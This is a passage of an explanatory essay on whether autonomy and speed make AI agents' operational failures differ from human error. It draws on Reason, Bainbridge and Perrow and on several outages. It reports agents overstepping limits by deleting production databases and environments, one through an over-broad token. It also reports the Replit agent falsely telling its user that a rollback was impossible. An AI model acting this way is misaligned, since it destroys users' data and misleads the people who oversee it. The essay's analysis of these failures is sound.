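# Whether autonomy and speed change the risk of operational failures compared with human error

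## Operational failure, human error and the parts of a risk profile

Companies run databases, trading systems and transport networks with a mix of human staff and automation, and both sometimes cause unintended losses. When an automated system causes the loss, some people point out that a person could have done the same damage, while others reply that a fast, unsupervised system poses a different risk. The argument has intensified since companies began letting AI agents (AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a user's goal) work on production systems, the live systems that customers depend on.

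A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, led to a typical dispute over the cause. Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report* relays what AWS staff told the Financial Times: engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes by itself, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. A service for tracking cloud spending then went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent act without intervention and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

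### Operational failure and human error

An operational failure is an unintended loss of service, data, money or safety that occurs during a system's operation and is not caused by an attacker. Most large outages fit this definition. In *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, Haranas (2026) mainly blames software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems for the year's major incidents at AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Cloudflare. The definition also covers cases where an agent does something its user has forbidden, as long as no outsider caused it to. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes in July 2025.

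Human error is an action or omission that departs from what the person intended or what the job required. The usual classification comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who sorted errors by where they occur between plan and action. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries it out badly. Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, retells the slip that got Reason interested in the subject. He was making tea in the early 1970s when his cat began to howl for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. A lapse is a similar failure, but of memory, such as forgetting a step.

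In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong. They may have applied a ready-made solution to a problem it does not fit, or had to work out a solution because no ready-made one existed. Reason thought mistakes were much harder to detect than slips. Someone who checks their work against a bad plan will find that they followed it. His theory is about human minds, but the distinction applies reasonably well to software. If the staff account of the Kiro outage is right, the agent made something like a mistake, because it carried out a bad plan correctly.

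Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, distinguishes errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. He describes errors as problems of handling information and violations as problems of motivation. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster involved both. A slip left the reactor running at too low a power, and the operators then knowingly continued their test against the safety procedures.

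Failures also differ in when they do harm. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) uses "active failures" for errors and violations that do harm at once, typically by front-line staff such as pilots or control-room operators. Latent failures are earlier decisions whose bad effects lie dormant until something local triggers them. Reason later preferred the term "latent conditions". In *Human error*, Reason (2000) traces them to designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and adds that the original decision need not have been mistaken. Some latent conditions, such as understaffing and time pressure, make errors more likely. Others, such as design flaws and alarms that nobody trusts, leave gaps in the defences. He compares the defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep moving, and harm usually requires the holes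 in many slices to line up.

In software, the latent condition is often a defect in the code. For example, IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* says that Microsoft, in a preliminary report, traced its global outage of November 2026 to a defect that had entered its servers in July and did no harm until traffic patterns changed.

### Autonomy and speed

Autonomy is how much a system decides and does between one point where a person takes part and the next. Wang and Zhu's team use much the same measure, and they stress that whoever deploys an agent sets its autonomy when they deploy it, so the same model can fail differently on the same task in two different set-ups. They contrast three incidents. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeatedly declared its love to a journalist, the journalist could close the window. In the Replit case, the founder learned of the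 deletion after it was complete. In the Kiro outage, the customers who lost service had never dealt with the agent.

Autonomy is therefore different from ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design a very capable agent to stop regularly for feedback, or leave a weak one to run alone on a simple, well-defined task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) says an agent's technical ability should inform, but not determine, how much autonomy an organisation allows it. Yet most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). In everyday use, individuals often choose how much autonomy to allow. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets users set when it must check back with them, and that some programmers prefer fewer checks because they save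 time.

Speed is the number of consequential actions an operator completes per unit of time. A consequential action, such as deleting a file, placing an order or rerouting a train, changes something in the world. By this definition, a program that computes for an hour without changing anything has a speed of zero.

The two properties can occur separately, as four cases make clear.

- **A script that a person starts is fast but not autonomous.** In early 2017 an employee of S3, Amazon's online storage service, was looking into a slow billing system and ran a command from an established playbook. Fortune (2017), following Amazon's own account, identifies that command as the start of an outage that lasted from 9:37 in the morning until 1:54 in the afternoon. A person took the decision, and the software carried it out at machine speed.
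- **A contractor left alone in a house is autonomous but slow.** She may decide for herself which walls to open up, and nobody may check until Friday. But an owner who drops in on Tuesday will find one wrong hole in one wall, and can stop her there.
- **An engineer who types commands one at a time is neither.** He reads each result before he goes on, and a colleague approves every change.
- **An AI agent with production access is both.** It can choose its own next step and complete it before anyone has read about the last one.

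PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, had the last of these failures in April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor, ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent hit a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it itself. It used an access token (a digital key) that was meant for a narrow purpose but gave access to much of the company's account with Railway, its cloud provider. One command then deleted the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that the disruption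 lasted more than 30 hours and that the developers had almost no chance to step in.

Most of these details come from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who had an interest in how readers saw the event. Even on his account, autonomy and speed had different effects. A person who typed the same deletion command would have lost the data just as quickly, so speed alone does not distinguish the agent from a person. Because the agent was autonomous, it went from a failed login to a deletion without any person deciding to delete anything. The remedies also differ, since requiring a person to confirm every deletion reduces autonomy, while a one-hour delay before any deletion takes effect reduces speed and leaves the agent as free to decide as before.

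### The five parts of a risk profile

People who compare the risks of two operators often compare one number, the expected yearly loss:

expected yearly loss = failures per year × average loss per failure

This number leaves out much of what matters to the people who bear the loss. A risk profile combines the frequency, severity, correlation, detection time and reversibility of failures. Suppose two firms, A and B, each run payroll for 100 shops.

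| Part | What it measures | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often failures happen | 100 a year | A one-in-ten chance of one failure each year |
| Severity | How much each failure costs | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Correlation | How far failures occur together | Each error affects one shop, independently of the others | One fault affects all 100 shops on the same night |
| Detection time | How long until someone or something recognises the failure | Same day | Three weeks |
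| Reversibility | How far anyone can undo the damage | A clerk corrects the payment | Some records are gone for good |

Both firms expect to lose $100,000 a year (100 × $1,000 for A and 0.1 × $1,000,000 for B). If each has reserves of $500,000, Firm A would need 500 errors in a single year to use them up, five times its average. Firm B loses nothing in nine years out of ten on average, but a single failure would bankrupt it. Its chance of at least one failure within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The arithmetic is the same whether people or machines do the work, so Firm B could be a single overworked accountant with the only copy of the records.

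The five parts affect one another. Correlation is closely tied to reach, the number of systems or people that one failure affects, which engineers call the "blast radius". Correlation is high when many parts share a defect, a design or a dependency, because they can then fail together in a "common-cause failure". Detection time and reversibility both affect severity, but they deserve separate entries because an organisation can improve them without preventing any failures, for example by using a better alarm to shorten the loss or a separate backup to limit it. Haranas cites an estimate by New Relic, a company that sells monitoring software, that a high-impact business outage costs about $31,000 a minute on average. New Relic has reasons to favour a high figure, but even at a tenth of that rate, an hour's delay in noticing an outage would cost about $186,000.

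### Why "human" and "system" causes overlap

Amazon blamed a user and its critics blamed an agent, but both can be right because people write, configure and authorise automation. According to the newspaper, the engineers did not need a second person's approval before making changes, although AWS would normally require it. Amazon says that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The lack of a second approval and the broad permissions would not have deleted an environment by themselves, but the agent could not have deleted one without those permissions. An incident monitor at the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, lists the event as an AI incident. Its AI-generated summary, OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), also records that Amazon attributed the outage to user error.

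Reason's 1990 paper describes accidents of this sort as the product of many causes, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". The PocketOS deletion closely fits this description. The cloud provider's interface ran destructive commands without a confirmation step, the token granted far more access than its purpose required, the backups sat on the same volume as the data, and the agent guessed. If any one of these had been different, the company would probably have kept most of its data.

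Reason also cited an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a nuclear industry body, which found 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. The institute classed 52% as human performance problems, 33% as design deficiencies and 7% as manufacturing deficiencies. Reason added these together and concluded that people had created at least 92% of the root causes, while operators had initiated only about 8%. The data are old and come from a single industry, and assigning a root cause always takes some judgement. But the gap between the two figures is so wide that "a human caused it" conveys very little, because the phrase covers both the operator at the controls and the designer who left the project years earlier.

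If any human contribution makes a failure a human error, then every automation failure is a human error, because someone installed the system. It is more useful to hold the permissions, backups and approval rules fixed and examine which parts of the risk profile change when an automated system replaces a person doing the same work. Amazon's reply that manual work could have caused the same problem shows that such a failure is possible without an agent, but not how often it would happen or how soon anyone would notice.

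Automation can also contribute to a failure without touching the system that fails. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) covers a series of outages that hit email, flights and banking in the United States in November 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed them to organisations patching and upgrading old systems. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that companies and agencies feel pressure to patch them immediately, often all at once. If he is right, AI created the time pressure under which people produced the faulty updates, and time pressure is one of Reason's examples of a latent condition. Microsoft's outage fits this explanation poorly, since the defect dated from July and a routine redirection of traffic helped to expose it.

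There are three competing views of how autonomy and speed change the risk profile. The first is that these are ordinary failures, because weak permissions, missing backups and skipped reviews cause the damage whether a person or an automated system issues the command. The second is that automation creates new kinds of failure that a person in the same position would not have caused. The third is that automation brings fewer but larger failures, so harm falls in an average year but rises in the worst one.

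## The view that these are ordinary failures with a new label

People who see AI-related outages as ordinary failures argue that the company's decisions determine the damage. A destructive command does lasting harm only if the system accepts it and nobody can quickly reverse it. An AI agent can issue the command, but the company decides what the agent's credentials allow, who has to approve a change and whether anyone tests the backups. If the company makes these decisions badly, in their view, a tired engineer or a faulty script will sooner or later cause much the same loss as an agent.

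Recent deletions by coding agents fit this argument well. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the Replit and PocketOS deletions with one at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. In all three cases the agent's instructions did not stop it, and the data survived because a copy existed somewhere the agent could not reach. Replit's platform rolled the database back, although the agent had told the founder this was impossible. PocketOS's cloud provider restored the data from its own backups and then changed its interface to delay deletions, which protects customers from careless employees as much as from agents.

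Alexey Grigorev, the engineer running the agent in the DataTalks.Club case, largely blamed himself. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that a small set-up mistake on Grigorev's new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real and which were safe to delete. The agent then ran a command to destroy every cloud resource on an out-of-date list, which deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. Grigorev got the data back a day later because AWS support had another snapshot. He wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent make and execute the changes from start to finish.

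*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which looks at how insurers could reconstruct such losses, finds that neither the Replit nor the PocketOS set-up properly separated authority over development work from authority over production.

### The December 2025 outage at AWS

Amazon has made the best-known version of this argument, in its dispute with the Financial Times over the Kiro outage. The newspaper published its account in February 2026, about two months after the outage. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment." The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that Amazon had posted an internal postmortem. AWS never released it, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* points out, so outsiders cannot check what the agent did.

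Amazon responded on 20 February in a blog post and statements to journalists. It confirmed a disruption to the spending tracker, AWS Cost Explorer, and traced it to a "misconfigured role" (a set of permissions that was set up incorrectly). It said that the disruption affected one of its 39 regions (areas served by their own data centres), that computing, storage and databases kept working, and that no customer had inquired about it. It told the Financial Times that the problem was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and pointed out that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before every action. In its published statements, Amazon did not say whether the engineer had changed that default.

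The two sides also disagreed about a second event. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees linked an earlier outage to Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. Amazon's blog post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon.

| Point | Financial Times account | Amazon's account | Status |
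|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer failed in mainland China in December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| An AI tool was involved | Yes | Yes, by coincidence | Agreed |
| Permissions were too broad | The tool had the operator's permissions | The engineer had more than expected | Largely agreed |
| Kiro chose to delete the environment | Yes, from four people | Neither confirmed nor denied | Rests on unnamed sources |
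| The interruption lasted 13 hours | Yes, from four people | "Brief", with no figure | Rests on unnamed sources |
| Nobody else had to approve the change | Yes | No direct answer | Reported, not denied |
| A second event affected AWS | Yes, from employees | It happened elsewhere in Amazon | Contested |
| The main cause | An agent working without intervention | Misconfigured access controls | Contested |

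Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, and some of the staff who spoke to the newspaper were unhappy that the company was pushing them to use AI tools. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon disputed several smaller details and had good reason to deny the deletion if it could, so the staff are probably right that it happened.

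Even so, the staff account supports much of Amazon's argument. If the agent had the operator's permissions and nobody else had to approve its changes, the access controls were weak regardless of what the agent did. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", nothing should have that much access to production without peer review.

### The March 2026 outages on Amazon.com

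Three weeks later, a similar dispute began over Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that prevented shoppers from checking out. The losses were far larger than in December. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives reported figures of 120,000 lost orders for an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million for another on 5 March.

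An internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone removed the phrase before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The published reports do not show whether the phrase was removed because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

In its second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then allowed this "user error" to have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims.

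If Amazon's description is accurate, this incident supports the ordinary-failure view better than the Kiro outage does. The AI tool only gave advice, and an engineer acted on it. An out-of-date manual or a misinformed colleague could have had the same effect. *Governing AI Agents*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, treats the March outages as evidence that agents without guardrails bring "a new category of risk". It stresses that the tool's advice was confident as well as wrong. That confidence may matter, because an engineer who opened the wiki page directly might have noticed its age. But the danger would then come from how people use advice, not from autonomy or speed.

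Amazon's response to the March outages also fits the ordinary-failure view. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a 90-day programme of extra approvals, documentation and automated checks for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both accounts can be true, because the reported rules depend on which system an engineer is changing, not on whether the engineer used AI. But Roytburg also cites an internal note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He seems to have thought that the new tools needed some rules of their own.

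### A deletion by hand at GitLab

On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted about 300 gigabytes of data from the company's production database by hand. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the sequence of events.

GitLab.com ran a primary database and a secondary, a standby that copied every change. At about 23:00 UTC, heavy load made the secondary fall so far behind that engineers had to rebuild it by emptying its data directory and copying everything across again. They emptied the directory, but the copying tool hung without a useful message. About half an hour later, an engineer, suspecting that the failed attempts had left files behind, went to empty the directory again but accidentally ran the deletion on the primary. The engineer stopped it a second or two after noticing, but the data was already gone.

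In Reason's terms, running the command on the wrong server was a slip, and the diagnosis behind it was a mistake. The tool was waiting silently for the primary to respond, as it normally does, so emptying the right directory would probably have achieved nothing either. The documentation did not make this behavior clear.

The backups failed too. The daily backup program was the wrong version for the database, so it stopped with an error each time and left the backup store empty. Warning emails went out, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed the other methods were enough. The best remaining copy was one an engineer had made about six hours earlier for the staging environment. Restoring it took about 18 hours because the disks were slow, and GitLab estimated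 that it permanently lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts.

GitLab wrote little about the engineer in its analysis. It traced the long recovery to nobody being responsible for testing the backups. Its remedies included clearer labels showing which server an engineer was using, hourly snapshots and an assigned owner for data durability. GitLab said its main focus was improving recovery rather than preventing engineers from running certain commands.

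The incident closely resembles the agent cases. A routine repair led to a deletion in production, and the usual backups did not work. As in Amazon's S3 outage, a person made the decision and the software carried it out faster than anyone could react.

### The counterfactual test

Amazon's remark that "manual action" could have caused the same problem implies a test of whether a person working with the same access, approval rules and backups could have caused the same loss. If so, the agent looks incidental. GitLab's deletion shows that such losses do occur without agents, and even critics accept this. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* agrees that a person could have made the same error, but objects that in this case Kiro made it.

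The trouble is that almost every case passes the test. A person can type any command that an agent can, and can write a script for anything too fast to type. A rough formula shows what the test leaves out:

failures per year = tasks per year × chance that a task produces a destructive command × chance that nothing stops the command

Suppose a company carries out 10,000 maintenance tasks a year, and its weak controls let half of all destructive commands through. If an engineer issues one such command in every 50,000 tasks, the company can expect one failure every ten years (10,000 × 1/50,000 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year). If an agent issues one in every 500 tasks, it can expect ten failures a year. These numbers are invented, and the agent could just as well be the more careful of the two. In either case, a person could have made the same mistake, so that fact doesn't show how often failures will happen.

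Gizmodo's reply has a similar weakness, because a single outage cannot establish a rate. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither of its rebuttals includes error rates. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, is scathing about both rebuttals but does not think Amazon's outages were unusually frequent or severe.

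The number of tasks can also change. NDTV reports that AI has let Amazon's engineers ship more code, which has caused problems in the usual review process. If a company doubles the number of changes it makes and the other two terms stay the same, it should expect twice as many failures.

But the formula also shows why the ordinary-failure view is useful in practice. If the company tightens its controls until only one destructive command in 1,000 gets through, the agent's expected failures fall from ten a year to 0.02, or one every 50 years. The agent is still 100 times as likely as the engineer to cause a failure, but few companies would worry about the difference. For this to work, the controls have to be as good at stopping an agent as they are at stopping a person.

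### Inherited permissions and peer review

Critics of Amazon argue that the usual safeguards were not in place in the Kiro case. According to Gizmodo, the company treated the agent as an extension of the engineer, so the agent could push its change without the normal approval from two people.

Under an ordinary two-person rule, two people consider an action before it happens. When a trusted engineer is exempt from the rule and types the command personally, one person still does. When an agent inherits the exemption and works without intervention, as the senior AWS employee described, there may be none. A company that waives the second check probably assumes that the first remains, but the agent's autonomy can remove it without anyone changing a permission. The counterfactual test doesn't detect this because it replaces the agent with a person, which restores the missing check.

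Permissions also tend to be wider than any single task needs, partly because companies rely on employees to judge when to use them. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), whose title refers to entries in a public catalogue of software flaws, examines this gap between what a user asks an agent to do and what its credentials allow. It describes three developers who had turned off approval prompts because the interruptions slowed their work. Two of their agents then deleted tables from production databases. The tables were temporary and the developers had meant to discard them, so the deletions caused no harm and the organisation did not class them as incidents. The anonymised example cannot show how common such set-ups are, but organisations that count only harmful deletions will know little about how often their agents issue destructive commands.

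Supporters of the ordinary-failure view can reply that giving an agent an engineer's full permissions is itself an access-control error. Administrators have long known not to run automated jobs under a senior employee's account. This reply is fair and narrows the dispute, since both sides now agree that the agent should have had fewer permissions than the engineer. But it should have had fewer because nobody may be reviewing its individual actions, so autonomy is part of the explanation.

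After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, and both sides can cite the change as evidence. Amazon can argue that fixing the access rules confirms they were the problem. The Decoder argues that adding such safeguards only after the outage fits poorly with the claim of simple user error. Quinn describes the measure as review of AI-generated changes, but Amazon's wording covers all production access and doesn't mention AI. The measure doesn't show which side is right, because a second reviewer would catch a bad command from an engineer as well as one from an agent.

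*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records of agent-related events, calls agent failures "system failures", in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, access to tools and delegated authority. On this account, Amazon was right about the permissions but wrong to conclude that the cause was "not AI". Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We may be flying blind'*, reports that Amazon's own researchers have also expressed concern about autonomy, warning in an AWS paper that unsupervised agents tend to reason themselves into trouble.

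The team that runs Kiro's own service has since described how it limits an agent in production, in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026). The agent investigates alarms and recommends what to do next. In one case it produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes in the middle of the night, and the engineer on call then decided how to respond. The agent works quickly and largely by itself, but 96.9% of its tool calls are reads, which change nothing, and the team can put controls on the rest. Limiting an agent to reads restricts both its permissions and its autonomy, so Amazon's distinction between "a user access control issue" and "an AI autonomy issue" is hard to maintain in practice.

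## The view that automation creates failures of its own

People who hold this view argue that automation changes the work left to people and the ways a system can break, so some failures would never occur if people did the work by hand. They also accept that weak permissions and missing backups make failures worse. The argument is decades older than AI agents and comes from studies of industrial plants, nuclear reactors and airline cockpits.

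### The work that automation leaves behind

The classic version of this argument is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It describes designers who consider the human operator unreliable and try to remove them from the plant. But designers make errors too, and those errors become part of the plant. Designers also automate only what they know how to, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks. These usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

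Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions. After a long period of only watching, the same operator may overshoot like an inexperienced one, making the output swing around the target. The operator also has to step in when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge adds that operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

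Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that after about half an hour, even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, and someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. At GitLab in 2017, nobody realised that the mail server was rejecting the backup program's failure warnings.

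Bainbridge calls monitoring a fast computer "an impossible task". If the computer makes decisions more quickly than a person can, and takes more factors into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, although the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

Autonomy and speed cause different problems. Autonomy causes operators to lose their skills, since this would happen even under a slow controller that ran for months without help. Operators can't check decisions as they happen, largely because the controller makes them too fast. Bainbridge has a different remedy for each problem. To preserve skills, she suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds,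 she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a heating system slowly develops a leak. The controller opens the valve a little further each day and the temperature stays steady, until the valve is fully open and the building suddenly goes cold. A person adjusting the valve by hand would probably have wondered why it had to be opened further each day.

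Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning supported by other people's experiments, and it doesn't estimate how often the problems it describes lead to accidents. Some of the experiments she cites favour automation. In one comparison, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

### Automation surprises

More direct evidence came from airline cockpits. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on simulator studies, surveys of pilots and incident reports. Pilots describing incidents asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Sarter, Woods and Billings had named these events "automation surprises" the year before. In them, the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did.

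An automation surprise usually begins well before anyone notices it. A pilot enters a wrong setting, or the system changes mode by itself in response to its sensors and internal logic. The crew then misunderstands what the aircraft will do. The displays generally show the relevant information, but crews tend to discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may not be enough time to recover.

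Woods and Sarter found that the risk is greatest when the system acts without having just been told to, the crew doesn't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Only the first of these conditions comes from autonomy, and better training or displays could improve the other two. Speed isn't one of the conditions, since a crew can misunderstand a slow aircraft as easily as a fast one, although higher speed leaves less time to recover.

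Most of these misunderstandings had no serious consequences because the crews compensated for them. Occasionally, a series of small misjudgements turned a minor event into a serious one, which Woods and Sarter call a "going sour" accident. They object to blaming such accidents on either human error or excessive automation, because the failure lies in the coordination between the crew and the automation. They would probably have rejected both sides' explanations of the Kiro outage.

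Their evidence comes from the airliners of the 1990s, and they said cockpit automation also brought safety benefits. They thought going-sour accidents might make up a significant share of aviation's remaining risk, but did not claim to know whether that share was growing.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

While Bainbridge, Woods and Sarter studied people working with automation, the sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain why some systems have accidents that neither their designers nor their operators could have prevented. His theory, set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999), grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and is based on two properties of a system.

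A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot immediately see or understand. One of Perrow's examples is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked along a shaft into the engine room, turned to vapour and exploded. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the burning oil. Nobody had prepared for oil to reach the engine room this way because the ship was not designed with a connection between the tank and the engine room.

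A system is tightly coupled when its processes run very fast and cannot be turned off, when operators cannot isolate the failed parts, or when there is no other safe way to keep production going. Such a system has little slack, and its designers have to plan any substitutes in advance. Speed is only one source of tight coupling, so a slow process can also be tightly coupled if nobody can stop it.

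Either property alone leaves operators some way to respond, but the combination can defeat them.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Operators understand the fault and have time to fix it | Operators understand the fault but depend on responses prepared in advance |
| **Complex interactions** | Operators are puzzled but can pause and investigate | The fault spreads while operators are still working out what it is, and acting on a wrong diagnosis can make it worse |

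Perrow calls accidents of the last kind "normal" because they follow from the system's design, though he describes them as uncommon or even rare. He also warns that adding safeguards, the usual response, can backfire because each one adds complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes one such case at Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, which partly melted the core.

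The theory is hard to falsify. A plant that runs for 40 years without an accident doesn't refute it, because Perrow makes no prediction about frequency. An accident at a complex, tightly coupled plant may not confirm it either. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow says Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents, because a normal accident happens even when everyone tries very hard to be safe, and the managers there had not. Investigators can find some management failure after most disasters, so almost any accident could be excluded for this reason. It would be easier to test the narrower claim that, among systems doing similar work, the more complex and tightly coupled ones have more accidents that their operators can't contain.

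Other researchers answered Perrow by studying "high-reliability organisations", which do hazardous work with very few accidents. Their cases included US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. If these systems were complex and tightly coupled, good organisation could apparently prevent the accidents that Perrow considered inevitable.

Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations are safe largely because their systems are loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. On this point the evidence favours Perrow, but Dulac's team also find him too pessimistic. They say he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy (adding spare parts and backup systems), when engineers can also remove hazards,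 simplify designs and loosen the coupling. Engineers can also limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing every cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

Perrow accepted much of this. He credited better organisation and technology with loosening the coupling in air traffic control, and in 2012 he recommended building systems from separate modules so that a failure in one would not bring down the rest. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether companies will give up the efficiency that tight coupling provides. The danger from automation therefore depends heavily on design choices, such as whether an automated process can wait and whether someone can isolate it.

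### Failures that begin in safety mechanisms

Lorin Hochstein, who writes a blog about software incidents, has a similar idea about computer systems. In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017), Hochstein proposes that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual intervention meant to deal with a minor incident or "unexpected behavior of a subsystem whose primary purpose was to improve ...".

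He gives three examples from AWS. The S3 outage of 2017 began when an employee tried to fix a slow billing system. In 2015, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service by following a procedure that he presumes was meant to tolerate faults. In 2012, the software that monitored the health of storage servers had a memory leak. These examples are weak evidence for the conjecture because there are only three and he chose them himself. The conjecture also covers failures caused by manual intervention, such as GitLab's deletion.

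### The AWS outage of October 2025

A much larger outage later was a better test of the conjecture. On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to conventional automation that manages DNS records. DNS, the Domain Name System, converts a service's name into the numerical addresses of the machines that provide it.

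The automation had two components. A Planner regularly produced a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Enactors put the plans into effect, and AWS ran three of them independently in different locations so that the work could continue if one failed. Two of the Enactors then interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and began to apply it to a list of endpoints (the addresses that customers connect to). It ran into unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
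2. The Planner continued to run and produced many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor picked up one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. When it finished, this second Enactor started a clean-up process that deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
5. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
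6. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which had just become the live one. All the addresses for the endpoint disappeared immediately.

Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which separate processes happen to finish. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

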